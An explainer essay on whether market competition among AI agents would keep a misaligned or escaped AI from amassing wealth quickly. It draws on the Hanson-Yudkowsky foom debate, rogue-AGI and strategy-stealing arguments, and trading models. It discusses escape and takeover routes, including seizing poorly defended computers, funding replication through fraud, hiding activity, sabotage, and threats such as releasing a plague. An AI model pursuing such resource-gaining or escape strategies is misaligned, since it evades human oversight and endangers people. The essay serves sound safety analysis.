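# Would competition among AI agents stop a misaligned one from growing rich quickly?

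## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. People who study the risk from such systems often picture one that starts with few resources and tries to earn more through trading, paid online work, or arbitrage, which means buying and selling the same or equivalent things at different prices for a nearly riskless profit. According to an argument from economics, many other capable AI agents would be chasing the same profits, and their competition would keep any one of them from growing rich much faster than the rest. If so, a single misaligned system would stay small for a long time, and people would have longer to notice it and shut it down.

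### Why a misaligned AI would seek money

Saying that an AI "wants" money means only that it has an aim that resources would help it reach, which is true of nearly any aim. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, compares computing power to food, because an agent can do nothing without it. The paper also counts legal rights as resources, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery or the right to buy investments restricted to accredited investors. Money buys most of these resources. An agent with money can rent processors to run for longer or to run more copies of itself. It can also pay for data and software services, and hire people for jobs that require a body or a legal identity.

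Some experimental evidence suggests that agents will seek resources unprompted. In the simulations of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), AI agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, traded resources and negotiated over access to opportunities. The experimenters built in the scarcity, though, so the finding concerns agents that need resources to keep running. One project aims to put an agent in that position in the real world. COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* describes Automaton, a program from the developer Conway Research that sets up its own cryptocurrency wallet, obtains its own access keys for online services and earns money by its work. Its tagline is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." These descriptions come from the developer and are better evidence of its ambition than of a working business.

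How fast a misaligned agent makes money matters more than whether it makes any. Many small businesses and petty criminals make a living online without threatening anyone else's power. But an agent that started with $10,000 and doubled its wealth every month would have more than $10 million in ten months and more than $10 billion in twenty. At 10 percent a year, it would need more than seventy years to reach the first $10 million. Long before then, somebody may find the agent, and newer and more capable systems will probably have arrived to compete with it.

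### The argument step by step

A few terms make the argument easier to state. An agent's *peers* are the other AI agents of similar ability that work in the same markets, whoever runs them. An *excess return* is what someone earns above what the same money and computing power would bring in ordinary use; traders call it alpha. An *edge* is whatever lets one participant earn an excess return: information, speed, skill, access or lower cost. *Free entry* is a condition in which anyone who sees a profit can start competing for it. The argument then runs:

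1. Many agents of similar ability exist, so a misaligned AI has peers.
2. The peers look for the same profits.
3. Entry is cheap, so an agent that sees a profit can soon compete for it.
4. Excess returns therefore shrink towards the cost of earning them.
5. No agent's wealth therefore compounds much faster than its peers' wealth.
6. A single misaligned agent that starts small therefore stays small, relative to the economy around it, for a long time.

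Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the world, and the argument depends mostly on them. Step 4 is standard economics. The rest is close to arithmetic, since an agent that owns a ten-thousandth of all wealth, and whose wealth grows at the same rate as everyone else's, still owns a ten-thousandth decades later.

A story on the forum LessWrong, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, illustrates the mechanism, perhaps unintentionally. In the story, agents bid for jobs to pay their own running costs, and the successful ones spawn copies. Agent F learns to do the work cheaply, bids below the market rate, wins far more jobs and stays profitable. Agent G tries harder jobs, fails, runs out of money and dies. F's descendants inherit the low-bid strategy, which the story presents as a triumph for F. But once enough descendants bid low, the market rate falls to the level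 of their bids, and F's extra profit goes to the customers.

Critics have three main replies. The first is that the misaligned AI might have a capability lead, meaning it is much better than its nearest rivals or months ahead of them. Step 1 would then be false, because the AI would have no real peers. The second is secrecy, which would undo step 2 because rivals cannot look for a profit whose source they don't know. The third is law-breaking, which would undo step 3 because a fraud may be very profitable and still be closed to every agent whose owner obeys the law. Step 4 could also fail through collusion, where competitors keep prices or profits up together, either by agreement or because they have learned to hold back.

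### The debate of 2008

The argument's best-known precursor is an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself explosively. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's summary of the thesis as "a fast, local increase in capability". Hanson could accept fast growth but doubted that it would be local, with one project outgrowing everyone else put together.

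Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another. UberTool sells almost nothing and keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case Hanson knew was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, which built computer tools in the 1960s in order to build better ones. The team was years ahead of its time, but it displaced almost no one, and it dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and no small team can supply them all.

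A few days later, Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap between the best and the second best narrows when there are more competitors, when information leaks, when rivals share standards, and when firms buy inputs from one another. It widens when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread far less unequally than early life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input.

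That addition was central to Yudkowsky's case. If the owner of a bond that pays interest at a rate *m* spends the interest, total earnings after time *t* grow linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, wealth grows exponentially, *y* = *e*^(*mt*). An AI that rewrites its own program is reinvesting in its ability to improve itself, which Yudkowsky thought would make the curve rise even more sharply. He expected such a process to either die out or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. He also expected the gains to stay mostly with the AI that made them, because AIs with different internal designs could not easily trade what they had learned.

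Earning money entered the debate as a secondary route to faster self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors, improving so slowly that the changes it already had in mind would take fifty years. It might speed up by seizing poorly defended computers, or by finding some application with "effectively unlimited demand" and renting a great deal of computing power, half of which would earn enough to pay for all of it. Yudkowsky wrote that ten thousand times the computing power could start runaway growth even if it made the AI only ten times faster at improving itself. The competition argument applies to the rental plan, because work that pays for twice the computing power it uses earns a huge excess return. If peers can rent the same processors and offer the same work, its price falls until the work pays for little more than the computing power it uses. Yudkowsky's scenario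 therefore requires that the AI have few peers or finish before they arrive.

Hanson returned to this in his closing posts, writing that "the real sticking point seems to be locality." If AI developers share standards and content, and if systems improve mainly by accumulating content, the whole sector may grow very quickly without "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". To get that far ahead through design insights alone, a project would need a great many of them. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

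They also disagreed about how long a takeover would take. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting one within weeks. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would hold just as well if the explosion lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky responded that keeping a project secure for two years was "hardly unheard-of". Neither had an economy of AI agents to study. Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth and Yudkowsky from the evolution of the brain, and each thought the other had chosen the wrong precedent.

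### From AI projects to escaped agents

Hanson has kept to this position. In a podcast interview that Richard Hanania introduces in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson calls it highly unlikely that a fast AI takeoff ends the world. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, revived some of the same arguments in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. But he is a gradualist only by comparison, and gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to an episode of the SSC Podcast (2022).

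Christiano has also applied the logic of free entry to building AI. He argues that if someone can raise the money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a system that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect the profits in the meantime. This supports step 1, because it implies that slightly weaker systems would already be in use when a dangerous one arrived. The argument assumes that investors see the opportunity coming.

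Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, quote that passage while examining a different story, in which a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, and a single copy of Alice escapes. The copy avoids the "alignment tax", the extra cost of keeping an AI safe and obedient, so in the naive version it outcompetes Alpha. Xu and Shulman object that Alpha would start with between 100 and 1,000,000 times the copy's resources, so the tax would have to be very large to close the gap. The related strategy-stealing assumption is that others can copy whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence, in proportion to their resources.

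Xu and Shulman then partly withdraw their objection. An escaped copy has its own trained parameters, much as a hedge-fund employee who leaves still knows the firm's trading strategies. They estimate that a rival company might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for the parameters, assuming that a second seller would cut the available profits by only half. Ben Pace pointed out in the comments that two sellers can undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu agreed that perfect competition would do this in theory, and that this cost is very low for software, but had found no data on what happens in practice. The parameters are also worth less if step 1 holds, because a buyer can then get a comparable model elsewhere.

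Donald Hobson, commenting on the same post, denied that "resources" measures anything useful in such a contest. He argued that a weaker party can sabotage a company, steal its money or quietly redirect it, and that a takeover might depend on reaching one technology first. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, citing Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered far larger societies with small forces. This objection doesn't challenge steps 1 to 5, but it denies that the conclusion is reassuring, since an agent could be poor and still dangerous.

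METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, is less optimistic. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR's analysis of "rogue replication" found no decisive barrier to escaped agents multiplying until they did the work of thousands or even millions of people, funded by sources such as email fraud. This finding concerns the population's absolute size, and a population that large could still own a small share of an economy full of other AI agents, so METR's conclusion and step 6 can both be true.

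Economists have begun to study the question formally. Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, models a market economy of machines in which prices balance supply and demand. Szentes calls such an equilibrium evolutionarily stable if market forces contain the spread of a few "rogue machines" whose software has changed slightly. The benchmark result extends to machines a classic theorem about human markets, that prices can steer even badly misaligned and selfish participants towards an efficient use of resources. The result holds under perfect transparency, which Szentes describes as a theoretical ideal, and an AI that hides what it is doing violates that condition.

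### Two stronger claims

According to the argument, competition removes AI agents' excess returns but leaves their ordinary ones. An agent with no advantage over its competitors can still cover its costs, as most shops do, and owners of a scarce input (something competitors all need and cannot simply make more of, such as chips or customers' trust) can keep charging for it. Even if all six steps hold, a misaligned agent could pay its server bills for years on ordinary returns.

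Even if competition keeps any one AI from pulling ahead, a world of many AIs may not be safe. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, in reply to Hanson's closing summary. He argued that it is much easier to make the case that AIs will not race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. If none of them cared about people, they would all gain by agreeing to cut people out. Hanson answered that AIs would depend on property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate humans without wrecking those institutions. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about law and coordination, and it needs its own evidence.

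## How does competition remove a profit?

According to step 4 of the argument, excess returns shrink towards the cost of earning them. How this happens, and who gets the money instead, depends on what the agents are competing over. If they sell the same service, the money goes to their customers, and if they all need the same chips, it goes to the owner of the chips. In financial markets it goes to people who trade without special information, and a single well-informed rival can remove most of an agent's profit.

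### Undercutting

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the simplest case in 1883. Suppose two AI agents translate contracts. Their work is equally good, each spends $4 on computing power per contract, and customers always choose the cheaper one. If both charge $10, they split the market and earn $6 a contract. But either could charge $9.99, take all the customers and nearly double its profit. The other would then charge $9.98, and so on down to $4, below which they would lose money. Two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost, and adding more would not lower it further.

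Competition between two sellers is often less severe than this, partly because a seller may be unable to serve everybody. If each agent can handle only half of the contracts, undercutting the other attracts customers it can't serve, so the price can stay above cost. Capacity is less of an obstacle for software than for factories, because an agent can run more copies of itself by renting more processors, until there are none left to rent.

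Sellers may also compete by deciding how much to produce, after which the price settles at whatever level sells it all. Augustin Cournot analysed this case in 1838, in a book that Bertrand later reviewed. Here profits shrink as the number of sellers grows. If the price falls by a fixed amount for each extra unit and all *N* sellers have the same costs, each one earns 4/(*N* + 1)² of the profit a single seller would have earned. Two sellers get 44 percent each, ten get about 3 percent each, and a hundred get 0.04 percent each. Their combined profit also falls, to 33 percent of the single seller's profit with ten sellers and 4 percent with a hundred, because each seller ignores how much its extra output lowers the price the others receive.

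Cournot's version also shows the effect of free entry. Suppose a single agent could earn $10,000 a month in some market, and taking part costs $100 a month in subscriptions and monitoring. New agents enter as long as they can earn at least $100. With 19 agents, each earns $100. A twentieth would earn about $91 and lose money, so it stays out. The 19 agents together earn $1,900 a month, all of which goes to subscriptions and monitoring.

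Free entry can fail if newcomers have to spend money they can't get back. A second translator that had to spend $50,000 preparing would expect a price war as soon as it arrived, with no chance of recovering the $50,000. It might well stay away and leave the first translator charging $10. Step 3 of the argument therefore holds only if entry is cheap, and the fiercer the price competition after entry, the cheaper entry has to be.

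Undercutting also stops before profit reaches zero when sellers have different costs. If one translator spends $4 on a contract and the next best spends $6, the first can charge $5.99, keep every customer and earn $1.99 per contract. Competition removes only the profit from advantages that rivals share, so a misaligned AI that is more capable than its rivals would keep some of its excess return even in a market with many competitors.

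### Bidding for scarce inputs

Customers gained in the translation example because the sellers could expand freely. Suppose instead that only 1,000 processors can do some job. Each does one job an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, and customers will buy 1,000 jobs an hour at $10 each. The price would fall towards $2 if anyone could add processors at the same cost, but it stays at $10 if nobody can. An agent that rents a processor for $2 an hour then makes $8. Other agents notice and offer the owner $3, then $4. The bidding ends near $10, when renting a processor for an hour costs about as much as the work brings in, so the $8 goes to the owner and the agents again earn nothing extra.

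The economist David Ricardo described the same effect in farming two centuries ago. When good land is scarce, farmers competing for it bid up the rent until the landlord receives the extra profit that comes from its fertility.

Yudkowsky's rental plan, in which an AI does paid work to rent more computing power, could fail in this way too. Even if the AI's peers don't push down the price of the work, they may bid up the price of processors until its earnings buy little more computing power than the work required.

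The AI could try to buy the scarce input instead of renting it, but the price would normally reflect the rent already. A processor that brings in $8 an hour above its running costs will sell for roughly the value of those future payments, so a buyer at that price earns an ordinary return. To do better, the AI would have to forecast the shortage before other investors did and buy early. Other scarce inputs are not for sale. An agent that has spent two years earning customers' trust can charge for it, and a new rival can't buy the same record. Such inputs help agents that already have them, and an AI that has just escaped and is hiding its identity probably has few.

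### Trading on shared information

A trader who knows that a share is worth more than its price can buy it and profit at the expense of whoever sold it for too little. Much later work on such profits extends the model in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985).

Three kinds of trader take part. The insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders, such as people who need cash or have some to invest, buy and sell at random. Market makers take the other side of everyone's orders and set the price. They see only the total of all orders, so they can't tell which came from the insider. But a large total of buy orders suggests that the insider may be buying, so they raise the price. Kyle assumes that market makers earn nothing on average. An auction between two of them would produce this result through the undercutting that Bertrand described.

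Write *v* for the share's true value, *p*₀ for the price before trading, *x* for the insider's order and *u* for the noise traders' order. The market makers set the price at *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*), where λ is the amount each extra share ordered moves the price. Since *u* averages zero, the insider expects a profit of *x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*). A bigger order earns a profit on more shares but reduces the profit per share. The insider's expected profit is highest when *x* = (*v* − *p*₀)/(2λ), which on average moves the price halfway to the true value. The market makers choose λ so that the price is their best estimate of *v* given the total order. Let σv, the standard deviation of *v*, measure the uncertainty about the share's value, and let σu, the standard deviation of *u*, measure how much the noise traders trade. The insider's and market makers' choices are consistent only when λ = σv/(2σu),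 which makes the insider's expected profit σvσu/2.

For example, suppose the market expects a share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. If the insider knows the share is really worth $110, the insider's best order is to buy 1,000 shares. That pushes the price to $105 on average, so the insider makes an average of $5 a share, or $5,000.

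More capital would not help this insider. Someone who could afford a million shares would still choose 1,000, because a larger order would move the price too far. Kyle found that the profit doubles if the noise traders trade twice as much, so an insider's profit depends on how much uninformed trading there is. Even an agent with a monopoly on a piece of information cannot earn more from it by reinvesting the profits.

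Now let *N* traders know the same thing. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the result for a single round of trading, which builds on earlier work by Kyle and by Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer. Each trader chooses the best order given what the others are doing. Together they push the price *N*/(*N* + 1) of the way to the true value, which leaves a margin of only 1/(*N* + 1) of the original gap. Each also trades less than a lone insider would, by a factor of √*N*. The expected profit of each is therefore

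σvσu / (√*N* (*N* + 1)).

The dollar figures below continue the example, in which σvσu is $10,000.

| Traders with the same information | Profit of each, as a multiple of σvσu | Profit of each | Profit of all together | Share of the information that reaches the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.24 | $2,357 | $4,714 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.029 | $287 | $2,875 | 91% |
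| 100 | 0.001 | $9.90 | $990 | 99% |

Much of the fall in each trader's profit comes from sharing. If a hundred traders had split the lone insider's $5,000 equally, each would have received $50. Competition reduces this to about $10, and the other $40 stays with the noise traders, because one side's gains in this market are the other side's losses. With only two traders, competition reduces their combined profit by just 6 percent. A misaligned AI with one equally informed rival would have to share the profit but would lose little beyond that.

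Repeated trading changes this. In Kyle's model, a lone insider who can trade over many rounds spreads the orders out, and the information enters the price at a steady rate until trading ends. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) puts several equally informed traders into the same kind of market. They compete aggressively, and most of their information enters the price very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, all of it enters immediately, leaving them no private information to trade on.

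Two traders are enough for this, as Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994) note in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*. Each hurries to use the information before the other's orders reveal it. They would usually earn more if both held back, but Banerjee and Malikov (2025) found in *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty* that holding back can earn them less when they are very unsure how much noise trading to expect. In electronic markets, where trades may be milliseconds apart, one equal rival could therefore remove nearly all of a misaligned AI's excess return if both know exactly the same thing.

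### Why some profit has to remain

If competition removed every trading profit, nobody would pay to look for one. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that this limits how accurate prices can be. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, traders would get nothing back for the money they spent on research, so they would stop. Prices would then miss new information, and research would become profitable again. The market can settle only at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices then reflect part of what informed traders know, and traders' profits from the remaining errors cover the cost of their research.

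Adding a research cost to the earlier example shows roughly where the process stops. If it costs $100 to find out what the share is worth, 20 traders will do so. Each earns about $106 before paying for the research, and a twenty-first trader would reduce that to $99, less than the research costs. Together, the 20 earn about $2,130 and spend $2,000 of it on research. If AI lowers the cost to $1, the number of traders rises to 463. The price becomes more accurate, but the traders' total profit before costs falls to about $464, and they spend nearly all of it on research.

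An agent whose research costs less than everyone else's keeps the difference. With 20 traders in the market, one that learned the share's value for $1 would clear about $105, while the others cleared about $6. If it did the same for 10,000 shares, it would make more than a million dollars from opportunities on which its rivals barely broke even. Defenders of the competition argument would answer that the agent's peers are about as capable, so they can also do the research for about $1.

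### How long a trading pattern lasts

The insider's information is good for one use, since it is worthless once the price has caught up. Many traders rely instead on recurring patterns, such as the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. They can use a pattern again and again, but its returns tend to shrink as more people trade on it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, describe this with a half-life, the time it takes a newly discovered pattern to lose half of its excess return:

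half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

Here θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade anyway, δ is the extra rate that AI traders add, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, based on earlier research into how returns decline after academics publish a pattern. Without AI traders, the half-life is then 0.693/0.012, or about 58 months. They put the present half-life at 18 months, which implies a δ of about 0.027 a month. They took the 18 months as given and calculated δ from it, so the model did not predict that figure, although their abstract presents it as a consequence of the model.

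A pattern that initially earns $1,000 a month would earn about $83,000 over its whole life at the slower rate of decay and about $26,000 at the faster one. Each further increase in competition shortens the half-life by less, though. Raising δ from 0 to 0.027 shortens the half-life by 40 months, and another 0.027 increase would shorten it by only 7 more.

Meng and Chen break δ down into *N*φρ*a*/λ. *N* is the number of investing institutions, φ is the share of them that use AI to make forecasts, ρ is how closely those forecasts agree, *a* is how aggressively the institutions trade, and λ is again how far an order moves the price. Dividing by λ is odd, because it means that a pattern fades more slowly when orders move the price further, although one would expect such orders to close the gap sooner.

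They describe a second process, which starts when AI systems retrain on recent market data. Those data already contain the effects of AI trading, so the pattern looks weaker than it would without that trading. With a θ of 0.012 and a δ of 0.027, a retrained system would estimate it at about 31 percent of its natural strength. Traders then abandon the pattern and crowd into the remaining ones, which makes those fade faster. But new patterns keep appearing. Some come from rules that force people to trade, as when index funds have to rebalance or investors sell losing shares to save tax. Meng and Chen expect these to last longer than patterns caused by correctable mistakes.

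For the empirical part of the paper, Meng and Chen simulated portfolios that share the statistical properties of American investment managers' regulatory filings. In the simulation, the portfolios of AI-using institutions became 58 percent more alike between 2013 and 2024, while those of other institutions became 19 percent more alike. The typical quantitative fund's simulated excess return fell from 3.6 to 1.0 percent a year, but Meng and Chen had chosen the settings to match a decline taken from earlier work. The model illustrates how AI traders could shorten the life of a pattern, but proving that they have done so would require real trading records.

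### Similar agents and different ones

For AI agents, the most interesting term in Meng and Chen's formula is ρ. Human analysts who study the same company make different mistakes, so their mistaken trades partly cancel out. AI systems that learned from the same data by similar methods may notice the same pattern at the same moment and misread it in the same way. They then trade in the same direction, which closes the gap quickly. Meng and Chen set ρ at 0.6. With everything else unchanged, lowering it to 0.3 lengthens the half-life from 18 months to about 27, and raising it to 0.9 shortens it to about 13.

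Holden and Subrahmanyam's result depends even more on similarity, because every trader in their model has exactly the same information. They thought this assumption might be reasonable for company insiders but less so for securities analysts, whose information is likely to vary more.

Dridi and Germain calculated how differences between traders' estimates affect their profits in a single round of trading. They gave each of *N* traders a separate estimate of the share's value, with independent errors. These errors reduce everyone's profit when there are three traders or fewer, but a moderate amount of error raises it when there are four or more, because the traders no longer all push the price in the same direction with the same force. With ten traders, the best amount of error increases each trader's expected profit by 30 percent. With a hundred, the best amount more than triples that profit,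 from about $10 to about $36 in the running example.

However, the best amount of error for a hundred traders has a standard deviation about seven times that of the share's value, so each trader knows almost nothing. If the error stays at the level that is best for ten traders, the traders' combined profit still falls towards zero as more join. And although traders may be better off when everyone's estimates are poor, each would earn more by improving its own, so they all have a reason to do the research that makes competition fiercer again.

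Over many rounds of trading, differences in information can also make traders patient. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) summarises a model by Douglas Foster and S. Viswanathan in which each trader has a different noisy estimate and can learn about the others' estimates from the flow of orders. Traders who buy aggressively reveal more to their rivals than to the market makers, so each one holds back and waits for others to reveal something first. The paper also mentions a version with continuous trading in which, after a certain date, prices would have been more accurate with one informed trader than with several, so competition slows the process that is supposed to remove the profit.

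Agents have an incentive to trade on different patterns, since a pattern earns little when many traders use it. Meng and Chen doubt that this will keep their strategies different for long, for three reasons. The best data are available to every institution. Managers risk their careers less by using the same methods as everyone else. And AI systems can copy a newly published pattern within days, where traditional managers needed months. The career argument may not apply to an agent that trades for itself. The copying argument is stronger, but it applies only to patterns that somebody publishes or that rivals can work out from the trades.

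An escaped copy of a widely used model would be in a particularly weak position because thousands of other copies with the same trained parameters are working for other people. Given the same public data, it will tend to reach the same conclusions as they do at about the same time, so its situation is close to the case where one equal rival removes almost the whole profit. To earn much more than the other copies, it would need something they lack, such as private data or cheaper computing power.

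## How much faster than its peers would one agent have to grow?

An escaped copy that earns the same return as its peers stays the same size relative to them. It has to grow faster than a larger rival to catch up, and how long that takes depends on how much smaller it starts and how much faster it grows.

### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose a rival starts with *R* times as much wealth as the agent. The agent's wealth grows at a continuous rate *g* and the rival's at *h*. (Growth of 10 percent a year is a continuous rate of ln 1.10, or about 0.095.) After *t* years, the rival is *R* × *e*^(−(*g* − *h*)*t*) times as rich as the agent. The two are equal when

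*t* = ln(*R*) / (*g* − *h*).

The table gives the wait in years if the rival grows at 5 percent a year. Its columns cover the range that Xu and Shulman consider for a company's head start over an escaped copy of its AI.

| Agent's growth per year | Rival starts 100 times richer | 10,000 times richer | 1,000,000 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 198 | 297 |
| 20% | 34 | 69 | 103 |
| 50% | 13 | 26 | 39 |
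| 100% | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 900% | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The time an agent needs to catch a richer rival depends on the logarithm of the ratio between their wealth, so catching a rival a million times richer takes only three times as long as catching one a hundred times richer. Starting small therefore holds the agent back less than one might expect, and the competition argument has to depend on the difference in growth rates.

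The middle column covers Xu and Shulman's example of a rogue employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They write that even if unethical business practices gave the employee "a 2x higher yearly growth rate", catching up would take 13 years. That is right only if the employee's wealth doubles every year relative to the fund's. If the fund grows 5 percent a year, the employee would have to make 110 percent. If the employee instead makes 10 percent, twice the fund's rate, catching up takes 198 years. A commenter called Hoagy noticed the problem and calculated 189 years, which is slightly too low because Hoagy assumed that the employee gains 5 percent a year on the fund. The gain is actually 4.8 percent (1.10/1.05).

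Hoagy also pointed out that the money someone controls can grow much faster than investments gain value, because other people can hand over their own money to be managed. The asset manager BlackRock grew this way. An AI with a good trading record might also attract clients, but it would own only its fees, and the clients could withdraw their money.

The formula assumes that the agent earns its higher return on all of its wealth, however large that becomes, but many edges don't scale that way. Kyle's insider makes the same $5,000 with a million dollars as with a billion. Suppose an agent has an edge worth a fixed $1 million a year and otherwise earns 5 percent, like everyone else. At 5 percent, a permanent income of $1 million a year is worth $20 million today, so the agent never does better than if it had started with an extra $20 million and no edge. An agent that started with $10,000 would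 become far richer, but it would never catch up with a billion-dollar fund that also earns 5 percent.

An agent's advantage may also be temporary, for example if it comes from a better model that rivals soon match. To close a 10,000-fold gap in wealth in six months, the agent would have to double its wealth relative to its rival's about every two weeks.

### If larger economies grow faster

Growth rates may themselves depend on size. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an economy in which AI and robots do all the work. Such an economy can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so growth may speed up as it gets larger. The article uses the equation

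*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an initial lead widens. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, the second has only tripled by the time the equation sends the first to infinity. No real economy would get that far, but the direction is bad for a small agent. One that started 10,000 times smaller than its rival would have grown by just 0.01 percent.

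This calculation treats the two economies as separate. If they trade, each benefits from the other's growth, and Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It would also have to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to the scenario, since copying a discovery is easier than making it. A small misaligned agent could also copy others, but its peers could copy anything it invented.

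Forethought judges it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. In its example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as robots and factories, and has nine months before rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month, and governments would have to let this happen. Forethought estimates that each doubling would take about a year, although a later note says faster growth is more plausible if AI has already rapidly improved its own software. An escaped agent with $10,000 would need about 27 more doublings than the company.

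### Copying the misaligned AI

If the misaligned AI does find a way to grow faster, the strategy-stealing assumption implies that its share need not increase, because others can do the same. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. The humans divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep 99 percent.

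Christiano requires only that the groups gain "flexible" influence, which people can use later for whatever they decide they want. Money is the easiest case, because an AI that works for a person can earn it in exactly the same way as a misaligned AI and deposit it in a different bank account.

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In the games Taylor studies, each player chooses an action, the players' shares add to one, and the rules treat all players alike. A coalition that outnumbers its opponents 99 to 1 can split into 99 parts, each of which chooses its actions at random with the same probabilities as the opponents. All 100 groups are then interchangeable, so each can expect a hundredth of the total. The coalition has to know its opponents' strategy to do this.

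Small coalitions have no such guarantee. Taylor describes a game that rewards only the players who choose the most popular action. A majority can pick one of many actions at random, have all its members choose it, and take nearly all the reward.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog post, explains the idea with hedge funds. A fund with $1 million accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. If the competitor tripled its money every year while the fund doubled its own, the competitor would catch up in about five and a half years. But the fund can split its remaining money into nine funds of $100,000 that all use the competitor's strategy, and together they should keep 90 percent of the total. Ten funds making the same trade will compete away much of its profit, so they may all grow more slowly than the competitor originally did, but their shares stay the same.

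The post gives two reasons this might fail. The fund may be unable to find out what the competitor is doing, or it may know but be unable to do the same, perhaps because it has no machine-learning engineers. Getting the competitor's source code and data would solve both problems.

Strategy-stealing requires more of the peers than the competition argument does. Christiano wants humans to keep their share, so the AIs that copy the strategy have to work for humans. To compete away a misaligned AI's profit, a peer only has to pursue the same profit, which another misaligned AI can do just as well.

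### Where the assumption may fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers AI alignment the most important. If developers can build capable AIs but can't make them do what people want, humans can't use AI to copy the strategy. Even if developers can, some aims may be easier to pursue than others. Humans may find it easier to build institutions around simple measures of success than around complicated values, and easier to persuade one another of a simple ideology. AIs with simple, explicit goals may also find it easier to compromise and act together. Christiano thinks people could partly make up for this by pooling resources and dividing the proceeds, or by holding lotteries for control of the resources.

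Threats are harder to copy. If 99 percent of agents want one thing and 1 percent want another, the minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority has too much to lose to make the same threat credibly. This violates Taylor's assumption that the shares always add up to the same total. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is but can imagine it being "a big deal". Humans also have to stay alive and avoid manipulation, so an AI that needs neither food nor clean air could gain by releasing a plague or damaging the ecosystems people depend on.

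Most of these failures have little to do with earning a return in a market. Alignment affects returns mainly because supervision may make the peers slower or more expensive to run. But a small reduction in their return has little effect. If it fell from 10 percent to 9 percent a year, a misaligned AI earning 10 percent would need about 250 years to become ten times richer relative to them.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI risk, asked in the comments how the copying would work, since a misaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that people can't observe or understand. Christiano answered that the aligned AI could find the plan by the same method the misaligned AI had used, without having to watch and imitate it. Dai objected that this method starts from a long-term goal, whereas the aligned AI is supposed to follow its user's short-term wishes. Dai compared the user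 to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is taking better positions but can only respond by handing every decision to another AI that plays to win.

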